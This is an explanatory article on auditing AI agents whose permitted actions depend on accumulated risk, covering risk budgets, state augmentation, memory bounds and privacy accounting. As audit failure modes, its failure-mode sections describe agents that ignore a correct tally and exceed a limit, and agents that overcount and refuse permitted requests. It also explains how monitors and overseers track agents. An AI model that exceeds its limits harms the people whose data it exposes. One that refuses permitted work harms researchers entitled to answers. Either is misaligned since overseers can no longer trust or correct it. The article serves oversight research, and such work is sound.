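# Auditing AI agents whose permitted actions depend on accumulated risk

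## When do an agent's permitted actions depend on its past?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions, such as querying a database or sending a reply, and responding to the results. The organisation that runs an agent usually sets safety rules for it. Many of these rules concern one action at a time, such as a ban on deleting backups or emailing passwords, and an auditor can check them by looking at each action separately. Other rules limit a total that builds up over time. A bank caps the total that a customer may borrow, and a radiation worker has a yearly dose limit, so whether the next loan or shift is acceptable depends on the earlier ones.

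A history-dependent rule permits or forbids the same action, in the same visible situation, depending on what happened before. Agents already encounter such rules in ordinary office work. In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) audited a marketing agent at an online retailer. One of its routine steps was to copy an email campaign to an outside marketing platform. That step broke company policy if an earlier step had put internal pricing information into the draft. An auditor looking only at the copying step would see nothing unusual.

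### Agents, histories and policies

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a history as the sequence of actions and observations so far. In the most general definition, an agent is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. Histories grow and computers are finite, so a real agent keeps a finite summary of its history. After each step, it computes a new summary from the old one, its latest action and the latest observation. Its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, uses that summary. A memoryless policy uses only the current situation.

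If two histories leave the agent with the same summary, it behaves the same way from then on. When a rule permits an action after one history and forbids it after the other, the agent must sometimes either break the rule or refuse an action the rule permits. Most of the difficulties in auditing these agents result from this.

### The hospital example

Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent that answers outside researchers' questions about patient data. The researchers receive counts and averages, never individual records. Each answer still discloses a little about the patients behind it, so the hospital assigns it between 1 and 4 points of disclosure risk. Each research group may accumulate at most 10 points, which is its risk budget. The points it has used so far are its risk total.

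The agent may give an answer if the group's risk total, plus the points the answer would add, is at most 10. If a group's total is 6 and it asks a question whose answer would add 3 points, the agent may reply, because the new total would be 9. If the total is already 8, the agent must refuse, because the new total would be 11. The question's wording, the database and the agent's instructions can be identical in both cases.

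| Risk total so far | Answers the agent may still give |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | any (1 to 4 points) |
| 7 | 1, 2 or 3 points |
| 8 | 1 or 2 points |
| 9 | 1 point |
| 10 | none |

The right-hand column shows the permitted set, the actions that the rule allows in a given situation at a given risk total. The rule forbids nothing at risk totals up to 6, so an auditor who tests only a freshly started agent will never see it refuse, whether or not it tracks its accumulated risk.

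Counts that look harmless individually still add to accumulated risk because they can be combined. *A scalable, aggregated genotypic–phenotypic database for human disease variation* describes a genetic database whose designers had to guard against users subtracting one count from another. For example, a researcher could ask how many people in a group have a diagnosis and get 41, then ask about the same group plus one known patient and get 42. The difference reveals that the added patient has the diagnosis. The database refuses any query that matches fewer than five people, but both of these queries would pass because the limit applies to each query separately.

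Real hospital systems also use history-dependent rules, some cruder than a points budget. i2b2's *10.4.4.2.4 Setfinder Query*, a documentation page for software that searches patient records, describes a lockout for users who may see only aggregate results. By default, these users can run the same query seven times within 30 days before the software locks their account, which an administrator must then reopen. The software also adds random noise to its counts, and the lockout presumably stops users from averaging the noise away by repeating a query. SHRINE, a network for querying several hospitals at once, had a comparable lockout, but Harvard Catalyst, which documents the software, advised most networks to switch it off and later retired it.

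*MediNet* (Mateo-Navarro, Sarrat-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match, a platform for training medical models on hospital data without moving the data. The platform gives each dataset a budget measured in ε, a mathematical bound on how much the results can reveal about any one person. In the demonstration, the dataset has a budget of 15.0 and no single job may use more than 4.5. Three jobs at that maximum use 13.5, so the hospital's server would reject a fourth identical job. An administrator can restore the budget, for instance after a new ethics approval, and the system logs who did so and why.

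### The robot at the crossing

A robot's permitted actions can depend on its past just as in the hospital example, even when no one is asking it questions or keeping a total. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that must get past a hazardous region to reach its goal and incurs a safety cost for each unit of time inside. Two routes through the region meet at one point, and each keeps the total cost within the limit. A robot that switches routes at that point can exceed the limit.

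Suppose a robot may spend at most 5 units of time in the hazard. The green route spends 4 units there before the crossing and 1 after it, and the blue route spends 1 before and 4 after, so each totals exactly 5. A robot that arrives by green and leaves by blue spends 8, which exceeds the limit. At the crossing, the robot's position and its view of the goal are the same whichever way it came, so a memoryless policy lacks the information to determine whether leaving by blue would exceed the limit.

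An agent's permitted actions can depend on its past even when there is only one route. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives an example with two places, ten time steps and a cost limit of 5, where each step in one of the places adds 1 to the accumulated cost. The agent does best by spending five steps there and then leaving, but if it can't observe the accumulated cost, it has to guess when to leave.

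The standard remedy is state augmentation, which adds the risk total, or the remaining budget, to the description of the current situation so that the agent needs no other memory to follow the rule. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *Sauté RL* for limits that must hold on every run, not just on average. A new variable starts at the full budget, and each step subtracts that step's cost from it (they also allow for a discount factor). Costs are never negative, so a total that exceeds the limit stays above it, and keeping the variable at zero or above at every step is the same as respecting the limit at the end. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, the best policy for a version of the problem with a large finite penalty on overspending needs only the situation and the remaining budget. In the hospital, "a 3-point request with 4 points left" and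 "a 3-point request with 2 points left" become two different situations, and an ordinary one-action rule covers each.

Researchers still use state augmentation. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply it to tasks that continue without a reset, and point out that the added number changes in a known way, so an agent doesn't have to learn how it changes. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents by including the accumulated safety cost in the description of each step. State augmentation still requires memory, because it summarizes the relevant past in one number that something has to keep correct.

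An agent's permitted actions can depend on specific facts about its past as well as on a running total. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks, among other things, the highest sensitivity level of the data an agent has touched so far, which can rise but never fall. It treats a violation as permanent because "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email." *MobileGrail* (2026), a safety filter for agents that operate phones, keeps a list of completed operations so that it can catch a repeat of something the user authorised only once. It also records details that the agent has looked up. In one example, the filter needs a phone number from step 2 to check a recipient at step 6, but the number is no longer in the filter's window of recent steps.

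A window of recent steps is a common form of memory, and *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) uses it as a simple example of a state an agent might keep. It also fails in the hospital example, because it can leave out points that count toward the total. If one group's answers used 2, 1, 1 and 2 points and another's used 4, 1, 1 and 2, an agent that keeps only the last three answers has the same record for both groups (1, 1 and 2), even though the totals are 6 and 8.

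### Three tallies and where they live

The hospital example involves three numbers that can differ. The risk total is the true value, found by applying the rule to everything that happened, and it alone determines what the agent may do next. The agent's tally is whatever inside the agent represents that total. The overseer's tally is an estimate of the total made from the available evidence by whoever checks the agent, here the hospital's data-protection office. For example, a group's risk total might be 8 while the agent's notes show 6 and the office, working from a partial log, estimates 5.

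Where the agent's tally is stored depends on how the agent works. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the language model. It runs the model's tools, holds its memory and assembles its context, the text the model receives each time it runs. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise lists storing state and controlling budgets among the harness's jobs.

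A tally of accumulated risk can be kept in four places. It can be in the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. The model would then in effect add up the earlier points again each time, without writing anything down. The tally can also be a line in the context, such as "6 points used", which lasts until the harness drops it or replaces older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. It can be an entry in a memory file that the agent reads and updates. Or it can be a counter in the harness, which ordinary code increases after every answer. Such counters take little code. The smallest agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined has a harness of about 100 lines, and even that harness limits cost and steps.

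The harness counter can function as part of the agent or as part of its oversight, depending on how the harness uses it. If the harness copies the count into the context, the model can act on it, and the counter serves as the agent's tally. If the harness itself blocks an answer that would exceed the limit, it works much like a monitor, a mechanism separate from the agent that watches its actions and may stop them.

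An outsider can inspect some of these places much more easily than others. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates memory held in external stores, such as text and databases, as having the best support for tracing where an entry came from and what someone has deleted. It rates memory held inside the model, including activations, as the weakest for auditing. Even a tally that an auditor can read may be wrong, and the agent may not use it.

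### Four ways to fail

The rule for adding up risk may itself be wrong. Suppose two research groups each use their 10 points and then pool their answers. Neither is over its limit and every tally is accurate, yet together they hold 20 points' worth of disclosures, possibly including two counts that differ by one patient. Comparing the tallies won't reveal this, because they agree. To detect it, someone has to try to identify patients from the released answers or recalculate the loss by a sounder method. *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of models for deciding whom to test for HIV first, reports such a recalculation. The researchers had set their noise levels to reach privacy losses of roughly 1 to 8 on the ε scale, but the actual losses at the worst-affected participating site were between 22.1 and 224.1. A hospital that charged such jobs at the intended figure would undercount the privacy loss even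 if it recorded every charge correctly.

A sound rule does not help if the agent's tally is wrong. For example, if the risk total is 8 but the agent's memory file has 6 because the agent never entered a 2-point answer, the agent could release a 3-point answer that takes the group to 11, over the limit. To find the error, an auditor recomputes the total from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the results returned to it, and compares it with the tally. The auditor can read the tally directly if it is in a memory file, but needs a probe if it is held in the network's internal activations. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from those activations. Overcounting is easier to overlook. An agent whose tally is 9 when the total is 6 refuses permitted requests but never exceeds the limit, so an audit that counts only violations will miss the error.

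The agent may also have the right tally and ignore it. For example, the file has 8, and the agent still releases the 3-point answer. The actions in the trace can be the same as when the tally is wrong, with the same request, release and total of 11. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor needs the tally as it stood when the agent made its choice, and preferably an experiment as well. In a copy of the system, the auditor can change the 8 in the file to a 2, make sure no other record of the total remains in the context, and submit the request again. If the agent does the same thing whatever the file contains, the number plays no part in its choice. For a tally held in activations, the equivalent experiment is an intervention, in which researchers alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. The distinction matters for the repair because better record-keeping can correct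 a wrong tally but won't make the agent use a correct one.

Finally, the overseer's tally may be wrong while the agent's is right. Suppose the agent has correctly counted 8 points and the office has counted 5. The office may report the agent for obstructing research when it correctly refuses to answer, or may approve the 3-point answer if asked. The office's log may lack integrity, meaning that someone altered the entries, or completeness, meaning that it omits something that happened. The office may also misread a perfect log. A second record, such as the database's own count of the queries it served, can reveal the error, as can test cases whose true status is known beforehand.

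Cong and colleagues built 100 such cases, each pairing a history that makes the final action forbidden with one that makes the same action permitted. A language model that judged only the final action caught 9% of the violations. The same model caught 96% when it also received the earlier steps and surrounding records and had to infer the state of affairs from them. The agent's actions were the same in both conditions, so the difference shows how much an overseer's verdict depends on the evidence it has and how it uses that evidence. However, only about a quarter of the cases depend on something that accumulates; the others depend on a destination, an approval or a change of goal. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how well an overseer would do if it had to add up many points.

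## How much must an agent remember to stay within a limit?

An agent rarely needs its whole history to follow a history-dependent rule. The hospital agent has to know that a research group has used 8 points, but not whether the group used them on two large answers or eight small ones. Automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines, has an exact test for what an agent can forget. Two histories are equivalent under a rule if the rule allows exactly the same continuations after both. The agent can treat equivalent histories as one. If two histories are not equivalent, the rule allows some continuation after one and forbids it after the other, so the agent must be able to distinguish them.

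To apply the rule exactly, the agent needs one memory state for each class of equivalent histories. This is the idea behind the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the 1950s. Two equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same step follows both, so the agent can work out its new class from only its old class and the latest step. A monitor outside the agent could track the class in the same way.

### Counting the classes

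In the hospital example, the risk budget is 10 points and each answer adds between 1 and 4. The risk total can be any whole number from 0 to 10, which gives 11 classes. No two of them can merge. After a total of 6, for instance, the agent may still give four 1-point answers, but after a total of 7 the fourth would exceed the budget. Histories with totals above 10 form one more class, because nothing that follows can undo the violation. The counts below include only the live classes, in which no violation has happened yet.

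The number of classes depends on the possible costs as well as on the budget. Suppose every answer cost either 3 or 4 points. The agent could give no further answer at a total of 8, 9 or 10, so these three totals could share one class. The agent would then need six classes: 0, 3, 4, 6, 7, and "8 or more". If costs could be any fraction of a point, the agent could not distinguish all the totals with finite memory. It could still stay within the limit by rounding each cost up, though it would sometimes stop a little early.

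With separate budgets, the numbers of classes multiply. If one research group has a budget of 10 points and another has 20, and neither group's use affects the other's, the agent needs 11 × 21 = 231 classes.

Some rules that sound simpler need far more memory. Suppose an agent may contact each of 20 clients at most once. It has to remember exactly which clients it has contacted, and there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets. Counting emails is not enough, because an agent that has written to Ana and Ben and one that has written to Ana and Chen have each sent two, but only the second may now write to Ben. No encoding can work with fewer than 2^20 memory states, because two different sets would have to share a state. Some client would be in one set but not the other, and the agent would respond to a request to email that client the same way in both cases, so one response would be wrong.

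| Rule | Live classes | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| One budget of 10 points | 11 | 4 |
| Independent budgets of 10 and 20 points | 231 | 8 |
| Contact each of 20 clients at most once | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Twenty bits is very little storage, and any agent with a memory file can keep a list of 20 names. But the list can't be shortened, because a summary such as "contacted most of the clients" loses information that the rule depends on. The number of classes also matters to an auditor who wants to test the agent in every class, which is easy with 11 classes but not with a million.

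### A limit on the average and a limit on every run

So far, the number of points each step adds has been known in advance. When that number is uncertain, "stay within 8 points" can mean several things. A hard limit must hold on every run, a limit on the expected total must hold only on average over many runs, and a probability limit must hold in a set share of runs, such as 95%. The three can require different amounts of memory, even for the same task.

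Suppose an agent has a budget of 8 points for a task with two steps. The first step uses 2 or 6 points with equal chance. The agent learns how many points it used when the step ends, but nothing in the situation at the second step shows that number. At the second step the agent can be cautious, which uses 2 points and produces 1 unit of value, or bold, which uses 6 points and produces 3 units.

An agent that remembers the first cost can be bold after a cost of 2 and cautious after a cost of 6, so that its total is always 8. A memoryless agent could flip a coin at the second step. Its total would then be 4 in a quarter of runs, 8 in half of them, and 12, which is over budget, in the remaining quarter.

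| Policy at the second step | Average value | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the first cost | 2 | 8 | none |
| Flip a coin | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Always cautious | 1 | 6 | none |
| Always bold | 3 | 10 | 50% |

The agent that remembers its first step and the agent that flips a coin have the same average value and the same average risk, because both take the bold action half the time. It doesn't matter to these averages which first steps the bold actions follow, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It does matter to the hard limit, because the remembering agent takes the bold action only after a low-risk first step, while the coin-flipping agent sometimes takes two high-risk steps in a row.

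The same argument works for longer tasks. For any policy with memory, we can record how many times, on average, it takes each action in each situation. A memoryless policy that chooses actions in the same proportions will have the same expected value and cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes this as well established for limits on the expected value of a sum. When the probabilities are known, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best memoryless policy (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*). The unknowns are the average frequencies, and value and cost are both weighted sums of them.

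Tasks that run forever and have limits on their long-run averages are an exception. Yu and colleagues point out that these tasks may not have an optimal memoryless policy, so their analysis has to assume that one exists.

Castellano and colleagues proved with a small example that memoryless policies are not enough for hard limits. An agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. Its total damage must not exceed a fixed limit. The best policy goes left until the damage reaches the limit, then goes right. A memoryless policy that goes left with any probability above zero will sometimes exceed the limit. If the limit is 3 and the agent goes left one time in ten, this happens in one run in 10,000. The only memoryless policy that never exceeds the limit always goes right, which earns the least.

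### Why one added number is enough

State augmentation solves this problem by adding the remaining budget to the description of the situation. Castellano and colleagues subtract one from the budget for each unit of damage. They proved that every policy in the original problem has a counterpart in the augmented problem with the same expected reward, and that one is safe exactly when the other is. They also proved that memoryless policies are enough in the augmented problem. For any safe policy that uses the full history, some safe policy that uses only the current situation and the remaining budget has the same expected reward.

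The proof of the second result turns the hard limit into a limit on an average. In the enlarged problem, a violation is a single event, damage when the remaining budget is already zero. The number of violations can't be negative, so if the average is zero, every run has zero violations, except for a set of runs with probability zero. Never exceeding the budget is therefore equivalent to keeping the expected number of violations at zero, and a memoryless policy can always meet limits on expected values as well as any other policy can.

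Sootla and colleagues allow costs of any size, and also allow later costs to count for less. If each step's costs count for γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is a number just below 1, the update rule becomes:

new remaining budget = (old remaining budget − cost of the step) / γ

With a budget of 8, a cost of 2 and γ = 0.9, the new figure is 6 / 0.9, or about 6.67. The division is there because a point spent at the next step uses only 0.9 of a point of the original budget, so the 6 points left can cover 6.67 points of cost. (A total in which old costs fade works the other way round, and needs a different update.)

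Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty for exceeding the limit because learning algorithms can't work with an infinite one. They proved that as the penalty grows, the best achievable result approaches the best achievable with an infinite penalty. A given finite penalty may still be too small. In the two-step example, being bold after a first step that added a lot of risk gains 2 units of value, so with a penalty of 1 unit, the agent would do best to exceed the limit.

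Because the budget is the starting value of the added number, an agent can learn to work with different budgets. Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained on one budget could work with others, and that choosing the starting budget at random during training produced a single policy for a range of budgets. A hospital that raised a group's allowance from 10 points to 15 might then not have to retrain its agent.

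### Finding the permitted set

In the hospital example, an answer only has to fit the remaining budget, because the agent can refuse every later question without using any more of it. Other actions commit the agent to using more of the budget later. Suppose the agent must end every study with a summary that uses 2 points. With 4 points left, a 3-point answer fits the budget but leaves only 1 point for the summary, so the agent must refuse to answer. The permitted actions are those after which the agent can still stay within the limit, whatever happens by chance.

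Castellano and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Each action in each situation has a minimum budget, the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take that action and still be certain of staying within the limit. An action belongs to the permitted set when the remaining budget is at least its minimum budget. They prove that the safe policies in the enlarged problem are exactly those that never choose an action outside this set. With costs of any whole size, their formula for the minimum budget reads:

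minimum budget of an action = the largest value, over everything that could happen next, of (cost incurred + smallest minimum budget among the actions then available)

In the two-step example, the minimum budget at the second step is 2 for the cautious action and 6 for the bold one. At the first step it is the larger of 2 + 2 and 6 + 2, which is 8. The agent's budget of 8 is just enough, and with 7 points no policy could guarantee staying within the limit. If the first step uses 2 points, the agent has 6 left and may take either action, but if it uses 6, the agent has 2 left and must take the cautious one.

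For larger problems, a computer can start with every minimum budget set to zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Castellano and colleagues proved that these values converge to the correct minimum budgets. Starting from other values can give wrong answers, because adding the same amount to every correct budget can produce another set of values that satisfies the formula.

The formula depends on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are. This makes the permitted set easier to compute, but it can make a hard limit very strict. If the first step in the example had a one-in-a-million chance of using 100 points, its minimum budget would be 102, and an agent with 8 points could not start the task.

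Organisations that find this too strict may choose a limit on expected cost. An agent doesn't need memory to stay within such a limit, but storing a budget can still help, because it lets a designer decide which actions are safe separately from which are best. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) permit an action if its lowest possible expected future cost fits the budget. They also show that storing the exact remaining budget, the obvious choice, can fail when outcomes are random.

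Suppose an agent may accumulate at most 5 points of risk on average. An action that adds no risk itself leads with equal chance to place A, where the agent can finish without adding any risk, or place B, where finishing adds at least 8 points. The action is permitted because the lowest possible average is 4. If the agent then works with its exact remaining budget, it has 5 points in either place. If it used all 5 in A and the minimum of 8 in B, its average would be 6.5, which is above the limit.

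Brahmanage and Kumar's update rule carries forward only the spare amount, here 5 − 4 = 1. When the agent reaches a new state, the rule adds this amount to the least further risk it can expect in finishing from there. The agent gets a budget of 1 in A and 9 in B, which keeps the average at 5 or below. The rule can be stricter than necessary. In a simulated grid world with a known best solution, their method stayed within the limit but earned slightly less reward than that solution when movements were unreliable.

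In place B, the agent's stored number would be 9, but an auditor who subtracted past costs from the original limit would get 5. The agent has made no mistake, so an auditor has to know which kind of limit it is following before treating such a difference as an error.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

An agent needs little memory to keep a running total, but working out the best way to use that total can take an enormous amount of computation. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) studied how hard it is to decide whether some policy can keep the total cost within a budget with at least a given probability.

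In a small example with a cost limit of 5, the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal chance. The agent then chooses between an action that costs 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal chance. After a first cost of 1, the agent should take the certain action and finish at 4. After a first cost of 3, the certain action would bring the total to 6, so the agent should gamble, which gives it an even chance of finishing at 4. This policy stays within the limit in three quarters of runs. Every memoryless policy, including those that choose at random, stays within it in only half.

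The agent therefore takes the gamble when it has less budget left. This is the best it can do under a probability limit, though an auditor who expected more caution near the limit might report it as reckless.

Haase and Kiefer proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for processes that never return to an earlier situation. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no fast solution. For processes that can loop, the problem is EXP-complete, so the time any method needs grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description in the worst cases. This result covers limits that combine several conditions, such as "at most 5, or between 8 and 10". For a single upper limit, the problem is already PSPACE-complete without loops, but Haase and Kiefer left open whether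 it is EXP-complete with loops.

Haase and Kiefer's proof for a single limit uses a game in which an agent and chance take turns deciding whether to add the next number on a list to a running sum. The agent wins if the sum hits a target exactly. A budget normally gives an agent no reason to spend, so Haase and Kiefer made each cost bring a small probability of finishing successfully at once, in proportion to its size. The best policy then tries to use up the budget without exceeding it, and its choices depend on the sum so far.

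These results measure the size of a number by how many binary digits it takes to write. A budget of $10 million, counted in cents, takes only 30 binary digits but allows about a billion different totals. A program that examines every total will be slow for that budget and very fast for the hospital's 10 points. Its running time grows only moderately with the budget, so the problem is hard only when the budget is large or finely divided.

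A hard limit avoids much of this difficulty if the agent only has to be safe, because the formula for minimum budgets needs just one number for each action in each situation. The difficulty returns when the agent must also be useful. Haase and Kiefer proved that it is EXP-complete to decide whether an agent can guarantee a given amount of utility while staying within a given limit.

An agent that must stay within several limits at once needs more memory as well as more computation. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, consider requirements such as arriving on time in 95% of runs and keeping fuel use below a threshold in half of them. They prove that, for totals that only grow, an agent may need a number of memory states that is exponential in the size of the problem, but never more than that.

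Their method for finding a policy merges histories as described at the start of this section, keeping only the current situation and the current total of each quantity. It also merges all totals above the highest threshold, since the size of an overshoot makes no difference. With three quantities and thresholds of up to 100, this leaves at most 102 × 102 × 102, or about 1.06 million, combinations of totals for each situation.

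They also prove that if actions can reduce the totals as well as increase them, and there are four totals to track, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable policy exists. The proof uses the totals to imitate the counters of a simple computer, so deciding whether a policy exists would mean predicting whether an arbitrary program ever stops. They show too that for some combinations of limits on long-run averages, no finite memory is enough, because the agent has to alternate between its goals for longer and longer periods and keep track of ever larger numbers.

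### When the past total makes no difference

Instead of setting a limit, an organisation could attach a penalty to the final total and ask the agent to keep the average penalty low. For certain penalties, the agent doesn't need to know its total so far. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies these penalties for tasks that have a fixed number of steps and count early and late steps equally.

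Suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 0 or 3 with equal probability. The table shows the average penalty for each choice under two penalty rules, for an agent with no past costs and for one whose past costs total 5.

| Penalty on the final total | Past total | Certain cost of 2 | Gamble on 0 or 3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each point | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | certain cost |
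| Doubles with each point | 5 | 128 | 144 | certain cost |
| Square of the total | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | certain cost |
| Square of the total | 5 | 49 | 44.5 | gamble |

With the doubling penalty, a past total of 5 multiplies both averages by 32, so the better choice stays the same and the agent doesn't need to remember the total. A penalty equal to the total also needs no memory, because the past total adds the same amount to both averages. With the squared penalty, the past total changes which choice is better, so the agent has to know it.

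Marthe and colleagues proved that these two families, linear and exponential, are essentially the only ones with this property, as long as the objective changes smoothly when the distribution of totals changes. A hard limit doesn't change smoothly, since one extra point can turn a permitted total into a violation, so this result doesn't cover it. But they also proved that, for any objective with this property, adding the same past total to two options must never reverse which one is better, and a hard limit fails this condition. The exponential family also loses the property when later costs count for less, unless the penalty rule changes from step to step.

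An exponential penalty therefore discourages large totals without requiring the agent to keep a tally. It doesn't enforce a limit, though, because the agent will still accept a very high total if the benefit is large enough.

Adding the running total to the situation also works for other objectives. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this total the "stock" and trace its use to work by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott in 2011. They show that including the stock makes memoryless policies optimal for many objectives that would otherwise need the history, such as improving the average of the worst outcomes. They also trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the stock to set its target final score.

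### When the agent has to learn the rule

All of these methods assume that someone can write down how much risk each step adds. Often people can recognise an unsafe run but can't give the rule as a formula. Low and Kumar (2024) trained agents in this setting in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*. A constraint is non-Markovian if the current situation and action don't contain enough information to apply it.

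Each task had a dataset of about 400,000 runs, mostly with simulated robots and vehicles. A script labeled each run safe or unsafe according to a rule hidden from the agent. In one task, a walking robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold. In others, a vehicle could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. A neural network learned to predict the labels with around 97% to 99% accuracy. As it read a run, it summarized the past as a list of numbers, which it updated after every step. The agent received this summary along with its view of the current situation. The summary was something like a tally, except that the network learned what to record instead of people defining it.

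Low and Kumar then trained a version of the agent without the summary, which they report was "not able to fully comply" with the history-dependent constraints. It did worse than the full version in the tasks with the walking robot, a hopping robot and a car driving in circles, but it still performed reasonably well in almost all the tasks. The safety scores used in its training came from the network that processed the whole run, and Low and Kumar suggest that the agent learned which current situations tend to go with unsafe histories. For example, a robot that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for some time.

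The experiment supports the theory only in part, because it shows that a summary of the past can help but also that an agent can often use its current situation to guess what it needs to know. Low and Kumar also removed the summary from the part of the system that estimates how safe each action is, so the drop in performance may not be entirely due to the agent's own lack of memory.

### What memory buys

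An agent never needs memory just to stay within a single hard limit. It can always take the action with the smallest minimum budget in its current situation. If it starts with enough budget for that action, the formula for minimum budgets implies that after each step it will still have enough for the next one, even in the worst case. This memoryless policy therefore guarantees staying within the limit whenever any policy can.

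Such a policy may be useless, however. In the hospital, where researchers can ask unlimited questions, it refuses every request. In the two-step example, it is always cautious and produces half as much value as the agent that remembers. In these cases, memory lets the agent use its budget.

A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence that an agent keeps a tally. An auditor can learn more by checking whether the agent also gives the answers the rule permits when the total is close to the limit.

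With other kinds of limit, memory can make an agent safer. In Haase and Kiefer's example, remembering the first cost raised the chance of staying within the limit from a half to three quarters, and no amount of caution could make up for forgetting it. The same can happen when two hard limits apply together. Suppose an agent has to assign two night shifts to two nurses, each of whom may work only one. A coin toss decides who works the first night, and the request for the second night doesn't show who it was. An agent that remembers will always choose the other nurse, while any memoryless agent will give the same nurse both shifts in half of all runs.

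## How should risk be added up, and may the total fade with time?

The methods in the last section assume that someone can assign a risk score to each step, and that the scores add up to a total that never falls. The first assumption fails for the two hospital counts of 41 and 42, which are harmless separately but together disclose a patient's diagnosis. If the hospital assigned 1 point to each count, the addition would be correct, but neither score would account for the other count.

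Conversations with chatbots have the same problem. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe through a combination of acceptable turns, which a filter that scores each turn separately can miss. CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 test conversations, can overstate how well a detector catches them, because every risky conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn. A program that only counts turns gets a perfect score. In the paper's own test set, both kinds have eight turns.

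### Pricing one answer

Differential privacy, the source of the ε budgets in the first section, has the most developed theory of how to add up risk. It sets a worst-case bound on the risk each answer adds, whatever else the questioner already knows or later learns. The database must add random noise to its answers for such a bound to exist. An exact count has no finite bound, because someone who knows every other patient's record can use the count to work out the last patient's.

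The privacy loss of an answer, for one patient, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability with the patient's record in the database to its probability without the record. If the answer is three times as likely with the record, the loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a second answer is equally revealing, the two answers together are nine times as likely with the record, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so losses add. The figure ε limits the size of the loss from one answer.

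The loss can also be negative, because the noise sometimes makes an answer point the wrong way. Over many answers, some of the losses cancel out, and the actual total is usually far below the sum of the limits. A result called advanced composition uses this to give a tighter bound:

total loss ≤ √(2 × ln(1/δ) × sum of ε²) + sum of ε × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

Here δ is a small probability that the bound fails. For 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each and a δ of one in a million, the plain sum is 10, while this formula gives about 5.8.

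### When the next question depends on the last answer

Advanced composition requires the analyst to fix the number of answers and each answer's ε in advance, but an agent usually decides what to ask next, and whether to continue, after seeing earlier results.

A bound on total loss that is correct for a fixed number of answers can be exceeded more often when the analyst decides when to stop by looking at the loss so far. Suppose each answer raises or lowers the total loss by 1 with equal chance, and the bound is 3 after 4 answers and 4 after 9 answers. The loss is above the first bound in 6% of runs and above the second in 9%. An analyst who stops after 4 answers if the loss is already above 3, and otherwise continues to 9, ends above the bound for the stopping point in 12% of runs, because the loss has two chances to exceed a bound.

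Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, worked out what remains true when the analyst can choose everything along the way. The plain sum of the ε values is still a valid bound, because it assumes the worst at every step. Applying the advanced formula to the ε values that the analyst happened to use isn't valid in general. They defined two tools to replace it:

- A privacy filter starts with a preset budget. Before each new answer, it checks whether the interaction can continue, and it stops the analyst before the loss exceeds the budget, except with probability at most δ.
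- A privacy odometer has no preset budget. After each answer it shows an upper bound on the loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these bounds are correct at once.

If the analyst's plan is fixed, one formula can serve as both a filter and an odometer. An adaptive analyst makes an odometer harder to design than a filter. A filter only has to enforce one limit, but an odometer's reading has to be right whenever the analyst chooses to stop, including when the noise has made the loss unusually high. Rogers and colleagues constructed an analyst who asks the same kind of question every round, tracks the loss, and stops once it is far enough above its expected value. They proved that no odometer can be as tight as the advanced formula against this analyst.

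The difference is small in practice. For a database of n records, the odometer's bound is at most about √(log log n) times the advanced formula's, and that factor grows extremely slowly. The gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually is in privacy work.

### What later work recovered

Rogers and colleagues' filter was looser than advanced composition by a constant factor. Feldman and Zrnic found a simpler filter in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2020). They measured each step's privacy loss with Rényi divergence, another way of comparing the answers' probabilities with and without a person's record. They proved that these losses can be added even if the analyst chooses each one after seeing earlier results. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) calls this kind of accounting the current state of the art.

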